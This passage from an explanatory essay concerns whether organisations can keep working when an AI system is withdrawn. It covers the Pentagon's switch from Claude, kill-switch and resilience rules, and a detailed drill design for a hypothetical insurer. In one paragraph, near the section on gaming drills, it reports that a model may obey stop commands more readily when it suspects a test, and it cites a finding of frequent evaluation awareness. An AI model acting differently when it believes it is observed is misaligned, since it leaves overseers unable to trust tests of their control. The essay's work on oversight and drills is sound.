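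These statements may be accurate. New models came out between March and September, so complaints from the spring, such as a contractor's remark that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, could well have been out of date by September. But both men had an interest in a smooth change. Michael had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and Sankar credits the ability to choose and switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth. The people who complained in March were not neutral either, as many liked Claude and had put time into it.

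Performance data could have settled the matter, but neither the Pentagon nor Palantir published any. Useful data would include how long analysts took to answer the same kind of question before and after the change, and how often they were wrong. Errors are a particular concern because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people over-rely on machines, told Scientific American that she worried about the early stages of the change. Staff had learned where to double-check Claude, and they might keep checking those places while its replacement made mistakes elsewhere. Such a drop in accuracy would be easy to miss, so "no operational impact" might mean only that nobody had noticed one.

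One official in Vincent's report paid for Claude at home and said that 20 minutes with it produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official was complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so most of the twelvefold difference may have nothing to do with the choice of model.

### Ninety minutes' notice

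The year's other withdrawal was much more abrupt. In June 2026, two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, had to be taken down within 90 minutes.

Nobody can recertify a military system or train new staff in 90 minutes. At the insurer, about 375 claims would arrive in that time, and the twelve handlers present on a typical day could decide 90 of them. A customer facing such a deadline can use only the fallback it already has, so a takedown could be far more informative than a six-month phase-out.

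But surviving the takedown would not by itself prove much about a customer's staff. One customer might have switched to another model within the hour, another might have let the work wait, and a third might have had people do it by hand. All three could report that they had coped. To tell them apart, a board would need to know how much work people completed while the models were off, how many errors they made and how long they had to keep going. Like the Pentagon's phase-out, the takedown was not a drill, so no one had set a target in advance that a customer could fail to meet.

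### Replacing an AI is different from working without one

Hegseth's order called for the services to move to another provider, and they largely did. Sankar said the Pentagon now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models that anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The episode therefore tested *substitution*, the replacement of one AI system with another. A *human fallback*, in which people do the work without AI, was at most a stopgap for some tasks.

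Sankar told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours with AI. If the Pentagon lost Claude but had ChatGPT ready, it would need one trained person to plan such a day. If it lost all its AI systems, it would need 50 people to plan one such day every two weeks, or 500 people to plan one every working day, counting ten working days in two weeks. They would also have to remember how to plan without AI, and people can lose the harder parts of a skill when they stop using it.

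Sankar has a strong incentive to choose a flattering comparison, and outsiders can't check it. But unless he exaggerated enormously, a successful switch from Claude to ChatGPT is almost no evidence about whether the military could still plan at that speed by hand. The switch would have gone about equally well whether the military had 500 practiced planners in reserve or none, so its likelihood ratio for a human fallback is close to 1.

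The military may also have had an easier task than the insurer would. In March, Kahn described Claude as more like a chatbot on top of existing software, and said it could not trigger a weapon or any other real-world action. If that was still true when the Pentagon removed it, people were already making the final decisions. The insurer's system pays and refuses claims without human involvement, so removing it would take away the decision-maker as well as an assistant.

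Whether substitution is enough depends on why the organization has to withdraw its AI.

| Reason for the withdrawal | Would another supplier's AI solve the problem? | What the insurer would need |
|---|---|---|
| A dispute with the supplier, with six months' notice | Probably | Time to connect and check a second system |
| A sudden outage at the supplier | Only if the replacement is already connected and doesn't share the fault | A second system that has handled a full day's claims |
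| The AI refuses valid claims | Only if the replacement doesn't make the same errors | A comparison of both systems on the same claims |
| The regulator requires a person to decide every claim | No | About 50 practiced handlers |

Michael makes a good case for substitution. He said that, regardless of the dispute, the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. Having several suppliers also protects against a dispute or bankruptcy, and a second AI system would probably cost the insurer far less than 35 extra handlers. An organization that has shown it can switch suppliers has a real capability. Sankar said in an interview that Palantir has since put a lot of work into letting customers swap models safely (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn’t regret working with Anthropic*).

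Being able to change suppliers can weaken the human fallback, though. A board that knows it can switch may see less reason to pay for handlers to practice without AI, and their skills would then decline whichever system was running. The insurer would be badly exposed to any problem that affected every supplier, even though it was well protected against losing one.

The two claims are also easy to confuse in a report. Suppose the insurer replaces its AI with a competitor's over six months while still deciding 2,000 insurance claims a day. It could truthfully tell its regulator that it had withdrawn its AI system without interrupting the service. This would satisfy the form, like the boxes that Army officers ticked for training, even though the desk would still have fifteen handlers and none of them would have decided any extra claims.

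## Designing an AI withdrawal drill that can fail

The insurer can test its control over the AI in about a minute. A manager presses the stop control, the system stops deciding claims, and the manager switches it back on. This shows that the insurer can stop the AI, but not that its staff can decide claims without it, since nobody had to decide one in that minute.

An organization can have either capability without the other. The twelve handlers present on a typical day can decide only 480 of 2,000 claims, however well the stop control works. Without a fallback, an organization may also be unable to stop its AI in practice, even if the control passes every test. A manager who suspects that the AI is refusing valid claims knows that stopping it will leave 1,520 claims undecided by evening, and may well wait for more evidence. Some Pentagon staff put off replacing Claude because they were still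 using it.

### What the rules require organizations to test

American and European lawmakers have written more about shutting down AI systems than about operating without them. British financial rules instead begin with the service that must keep running. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Rules | Ability to stop the AI | Test of the service without it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
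| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Required of the largest AI companies | Not required | Bill in a House committee |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | Required for high-risk systems | Not required | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Operational-resilience rules (UK) | Not specifically required | Required, but the test need not be live | In force since March 2022 |

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users and shut it down. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill would not cover the insurer, which only uses AI, but it might cover the insurer's supplier. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could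 order a covered supplier to shut its system down. The supplier would then have to tell its users, as far as practicable, how the order might affect them.

The department would have to consider requiring a way to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the AI, but it could decide not to. The bill does not require anyone to test the shutdown or the backup. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), gives the government's shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as one reason for the bill, but does not discuss what those models' customers were supposed to do next.

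Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to reintroduce it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to decide not to use it, override it, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. A safe state makes sense for a machine that could injure someone. On the claims desk, however, halting the system makes the queue grow by 250 claims an hour until people start deciding them, and Article 14 does not require anyone to check that staff can decide claims without the system.

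The high-risk rules apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The listed insurance uses are risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so Article 14 probably would not cover a system that decides home-insurance claims.

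The British rules come closest to testing what matters. A financial firm must identify its important services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the most disruption it could accept. The Financial Conduct Authority's *SYSC 15A.5 Scenario testing* (2022) requires the firm to test whether it could stay within that tolerance in a "severe but plausible" disruption. The firm should consider scenarios in which it loses technology, key people or a critical supplier. It must test again after a material change to its business, which presumably includes handing 2,000 daily decisions to an AI system. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which oversees the financial soundness of banks and insurers, sets a parallel duty in *Scenario Testing* (2022).

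However, the FCA's guidance lists paper-based tests alongside simulations and tests on live systems, and the rule doesn't say which kind is enough. The firm also sets its own tolerance, although separate guidance limits that choice a little by telling firms to set tolerances that are appropriate for peak demand (FCA, 2022). An insurer could still formally comply by discussing the loss of its AI around a table every year.

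The Bank of England will add threats from advanced AI to its 2027 resilience stress test, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports. The test concerns how firms would respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. Losing access to its own AI is a different danger for a bank, and a bank might do well in such a test partly because its AI helped it recover.

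### Shelby's fictional fallback

Jonathan Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, thinks firms have confused whether an AI system is trustworthy, which is the main concern of the EU's AI Act, with whether the service would survive without it. In *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), he argues that a firm can have an accurate, fair and well-documented AI system and still have no way to continue if the supplier withdraws it.

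Shelby sorts a firm's uses of AI by how critical they are and by what would happen if the AI disappeared. A use is *substitutable* if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay. It is *degradable* if the service could fall back, within the impact tolerance, to a reduced path or one without AI, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules. It is *irreducible* if neither would work, so losing the AI would stop the service. Critical uses that are irreducible belong in the top tier, the "danger zone". The board should know about them, and engineers should be trying to move them out of that tier.

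A firm can get the category wrong if it relies on its documents. Many firms name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts it as protection only if the firm has staffed the manual process, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practice often enough to stay able. If a firm has closed down the manual process or let it deteriorate, he calls the fallback "fictional" and the AI irreducible, "whatever the register claims".

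The claims desk's AI belongs in the top tier, because twelve people can't do the work of 50. The insurer's register probably lists it as degradable, on the assumption that staff could take over. Shelby's own example, a customer-service chatbot, has a real fallback in a contact center large enough to handle every query. But the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact center while the chatbot works well, and each cut would move the chatbot closer to the danger zone without anyone changing its entry in the register.

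Shelby's framework is a proposal with invented examples, so there is no evidence yet that firms using it find more fictional fallbacks than other firms do. It also puts critical uses with a second AI supplier in the same tier as those with a human fallback, although the Pentagon's change of suppliers showed that the two need different drills. His advice to exercise the fallback helps only if the exercise could reveal that the fallback is fictional.

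### How AI can help a desk pass without it

A drill without AI can go wrong in all the ways that other drills do, and in some new ones.

The handlers may use a different AI. A handler with a long queue can paste a claim into a chatbot on their phone and copy out the answer. They perhaps wouldn't think of this as cheating, since the organizers only said that the claims system was off. Office software and search engines also have AI features that people use by habit. The drill would then test how well handlers work with a substitute AI, while the report described a human fallback. To decide 2,000 claims in an eight-hour day, twelve handlers would each have to finish 167, or about one every three minutes. Anyone who saw that rate would know they had help, but readers could miss it if the report gave only the total.

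The fallback may also contain AI that nobody has listed. Shelby points out that firms' AI inventories are often incomplete, because AI comes inside purchased software or a delivery team connects it to a workflow without telling anyone. At the insurer, one AI tool might read scanned receipts, another translate letters, and a third flag possible fraud. The manual procedure might require handlers to check the fraud flag before paying. If the drill removes only the system that makes the final decision, these tools keep working and the handlers seem less dependent on AI than they are.

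A third problem is work the AI did before the drill began. Until it stops, the system requests documents, settles awkward cases and sorts the queue, so the handlers start with files in unusually good order. This is preconditioning, even if nobody intends it. Organizers make it worse when they try to protect claimants by asking the AI to "clear the difficult ones first", because this removes the claims that unpracticed handlers are most likely to fail on.

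A model that suspects a drill may follow a stop command more readily than it would in a real withdrawal. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

### Proving 72 hours without AI

One proposal from AI safety discussions would require institutions to show that they could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with their current staff. They would agree on acceptable error rates beforehand and measure how long people took to get the work under control, how many mistakes they made, and what share of the staff had ever taken part in such a drill.

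The proposal's main example is a chemical plant, where shutting a unit down is clearly different from running it without AI. Independent safety systems can shut a unit down within seconds or tens of seconds without any AI. But running the unit by hand requires operators who know its normal settings, and a plant where AI has chosen those settings for years may have few of them. The proposal suggests a target such as stable manual operation within 30 minutes, which gives the drill a clear pass or fail result.

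Nobody has shown that 72 hours is the right length for the drill. It is far too short to reveal the effects of an outage like the one in the Irish health service, where restoring the systems took months. But a three-day drill can reveal things that a one-day drill would miss, including the effect of files the AI has already prepared.

Suppose the insurer has hired enough claims handlers to have 50 on duty. Each needs 12 minutes for a claim when the AI has already collected the documents, and 15 minutes when they have to request the documents themselves. The AI leaves behind one day's worth of prepared claims. On the first day, each handler decides 40 claims and all 2,000 get an answer, so the insurer passes a one-day drill. From the second day, each handler decides only 32. The desk falls behind by 400 claims a day, with 800 waiting by the end of the third day. It would need about 63 people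 on duty to keep up.

### A drill for the claims desk

The design below combines the 72-hour proposal with lessons from earlier drills. Each rule prevents a particular kind of false pass. The numbers suit the hypothetical insurer, and another organization would have to choose its own.

| Rule | On the claims desk | False pass it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Define failure in advance | The desk fails if more than 500 claims are waiting at any time, if more than 200 are waiting at the end, or if scorers find 11 or more errors in 300 decisions | Organizers describe a bad result as a success |
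| Remove all AI | Technicians cut the desk off from every AI service, including those in office software, and handlers put their phones away | Staff use another AI, or the fallback depends on one |
| Use the real volume | Regular staff take every new claim for three working days | A small or prepared batch hides a shortage of people |
| Keep the start time secret | One person outside the department picks the date at random | Managers borrow staff, or have the AI clear hard cases first |
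| Use outside scorers | People who don't report to the head of claims collect the counts and recheck decisions | Evaluators soften the result |
| Reduce the AI's authority after a failure | People decide all refusals until the desk passes | A failed drill changes nothing |

The two limits on waiting claims detect different staffing shortfalls. With 12 handlers on duty, the queue grows by 190 claims an hour and passes 500 before lunch on the first day. With 40, it grows by 50 an hour and passes 500 on the second day. With 48, it grows by only 10 an hour and stays below 500, but about 240 claims are waiting when the drill ends, so the desk narrowly fails the second limit. If the insurer set only the first limit, it would certify this desk even though its backlog grows every day.

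The drill needs a limit on errors because handlers can always keep up by deciding carelessly. Suppose the AI gets 2 percent of claims wrong, and the insurer would consider 5 percent unacceptable. The scorers check 300 of the handlers' decisions, chosen at random, and fail the drill if they find 11 or more errors. Handlers as accurate as the AI would then fail unfairly about 4 percent of the time, and handlers with a 5 percent error rate would pass about 11 percent of the time. Checking only 50 decisions would be less work but could hardly distinguish the two groups.

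Removing all AI works best if technicians block it first and then find out which tools have stopped working. A list of AI tools will leave out the ones nobody knows about, but a handler whose receipt scanner stops working will report it within minutes. Discovering such a tool is useful even if losing it makes the desk fail. The scorers should also look at how many claims each handler decides, for the reason given above.

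The volume of work depends on why the insurer is withdrawing the AI. Shelby warns that AI systems often fail by "silent degradation", in which they keep answering promptly while the answers get worse. Suppose the AI refuses one claim in ten, and the insurer discovers that these refusals have been unreliable for two weeks. Staff must then recheck 2,000 refusals, a day's work for 50 people, on top of handling new claims. A drill based on a supplier's outage would leave out this rechecking. The organizers could include it by adding a batch of old refusals, including some they know to be wrong, on the first morning.

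After a failed drill, the insurer could limit the AI's authority to paying claims and send every refusal to a person. Switching the AI off entirely would hurt claimants by creating the backlog that the drill had predicted. Sending refusals to people would mean about 200 decisions a day, which would take five handlers at the usual rate, or ten if refusals take twice as long. The twelve people on duty could just manage this, but they would have little time left for complaints. Claimants would have some protection from wrongful refusals, the errors that hurt them most, and handlers would practice on hard cases every day.

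The AI would regain its authority over refusals only after the desk passed a new drill. The 72-hour proposal sensibly suggests bringing the AI back as an adviser first, while people keep making the decisions and managers compare those decisions with the AI's advice. A penalty agreed in advance gives the head of claims a stronger reason to want a pass, so the insurer shouldn't adopt this rule without the rule about outside scorers.

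### Testing the drill

The insurer could test the drill by running it on a team that it knows lacks the capability. If that team passes, a pass by any other team proves nothing until the organizers have found out what went wrong and fixed it.

Running the drill on a team known to be unready is a check inferred from laboratory practice, not an established part of readiness exercises. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus also tests samples it knows are clean. If a clean sample comes back positive, the staff stop trusting the other positive results from that batch. Similarly, if an unready team passes the drill, other teams' passes are in doubt. The check also provides the figure that is hardest to get when judging how strong a pass is as evidence, which is how often a team without the capability would pass.

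The insurer can calculate that its present desk can't decide 2,000 claims a day, so it already has an unready team to test the drill on. If the desk passes anyway, somebody borrowed staff, the AI was still helping, or the scorers counted the wrong thing. The insurer should run the drill before it hires anyone, because afterward it would have to assemble a weak team on purpose.

A desk with less than a quarter of the people it needs is an easy case, though. Organizers can make the check harder by taking a team that should pass and planting one fault at a time. They could have a handler secretly use a chatbot, leave the fraud flag switched on, or have a manager slip in ten people from another department. If the scorers don't notice, the rule against that fault isn't working. Forensic laboratories similarly mix blind samples into their casework, but here the planted faults test the people who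 run the drill.

The organizers can run the drill without claimants by saving all the claims from an ordinary day, removing the AI's notes and decisions, and releasing the claims to the team at the times they originally arrived. The replay is less realistic than live work because nobody can call the claimants for a missing receipt, but it is good enough to find out whether an understaffed team can get through the day's claims.

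One failure by the weak team is only mild reassurance that the drill works. Even after five failures in a row, the team's true pass rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Replays can narrow this range because they are easy to repeat, but they don't test whether the drill would catch a weakness that nobody thought to plant.

### Companies that break their own systems

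For years, technology companies have used a similar practice called *fault injection*, in which engineers cause a failure on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds.

Google has run company-wide disaster tests since 2006. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), by Kripa Krishnan, who managed the tests, describes the program. Over several days, teams disable real systems and watch whether services and internal operations continue. The organizers also forbid certain experts and leaders from helping, to find out whether the company depends on them. In one test, a data center needed diesel to keep its generators running through a simulated long power cut. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card because the staff couldn't find the procedure for approving emergency spending, a problem that testing the generators alone would not have revealed.

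The ban on experts would suit the claims desk well. After a few years of using the AI, only two or three veterans may remember how to decide an unusual claim from start to finish. If they answer everyone else's questions during the drill, the desk may pass only because of what they know, and lose the capability when they retire.

Netflix went further by making failure routine. A program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Larger exercises, known as Chaos Kong, move all of Netflix's traffic out of one of Amazon's cloud regions. In September 2015, a real fault disrupted many services in an Amazon region for hours. Netflix reported only a brief dip in availability and credited the exercises. Most drills are never confirmed by a real event in this way. But the exercises showed that Netflix could shift load from one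 set of machines to another, and didn't test whether people could do the machines' work.

A drill can miss an organization's dependence on systems it leaves running, as Cloudflare, which helps run and protect many websites, discovered. Cloudflare ran its control systems across three data centers in Oregon. Before November 2023, it had rehearsed losing two of them together and had separately switched off the part of the third that was designed to be replaceable, but it had never switched off the whole of the third. When that building lost power, services that Cloudflare had considered protected failed because they relied on two systems that ran only there. The insurer would make the same mistake if it removed the AI that decides claims but left the AI that reads receipts running.

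### Protecting customers during a live drill

Withdrawing an AI system from live work can harm the people the fallback is supposed to protect. If an insurer's drill fails, a customer with a flooded kitchen waits longer for money without ever having agreed to take part. The insurer could reasonably ask why it should cause a small emergency to prepare for a large one that may never come.

The best reply is to run the drill in stages and agree on when to stop. The insurer could begin with the replay, which can't delay a real claim. If the desk passes, it could take the AI off a tenth of the live claims, or 200 a day. Netflix has used a similar method since about 2017. It exposes a small share of its users to a fault, compares them with a control group, and ends the experiment automatically if the exposed users start having trouble.

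The organizers must reduce the staff in proportion to the claims. All twelve handlers on duty could decide 200 claims in less than half a day, and the drill would appear to succeed. A tenth of the twelve is roughly one person, who would decide 40 claims and leave 160 waiting. The small drill would then show the same shortage as the full one, which would leave 1,520 waiting.

Only a desk that passes this stage would continue to the full three days, and even then the stop rule limits the harm. The organizers switch the AI back on as soon as 500 claims are waiting, or if any urgent claim has waited for two hours. With twelve handlers, the first limit would end the drill after about two hours and 40 minutes, and the AI could clear the queue the same day. Weaker desks would reach a limit sooner, so only claimants at a desk that copes, or very nearly does, would go without the AI for long.

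The stop rule protects claimants during the drill, but a stop has to be recorded as a failure. Otherwise the organizers can restart with an empty queue and report a completed exercise, as in Millennium Challenge, and people in a real withdrawal would depend on a desk that had failed its drill.

This reply is weaker where a short delay can do permanent damage. An insurer can still pay a claim late, but a hospital can't undo the harm from a missed stroke. The hospital could instead have doctors read scans with the AI's findings hidden, then reveal those findings before anyone treats the patient. Patients would keep the benefit of the AI, and the hospital would learn how accurate its doctors are without it. But the doctors would know that the AI will catch their mistakes, and the hospital would not have had to run a ward at the slower pace. Passing this test would support a claim about the doctors'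 accuracy, but the hospital would still need other evidence that it could treat a normal day's patients with the AI switched off.
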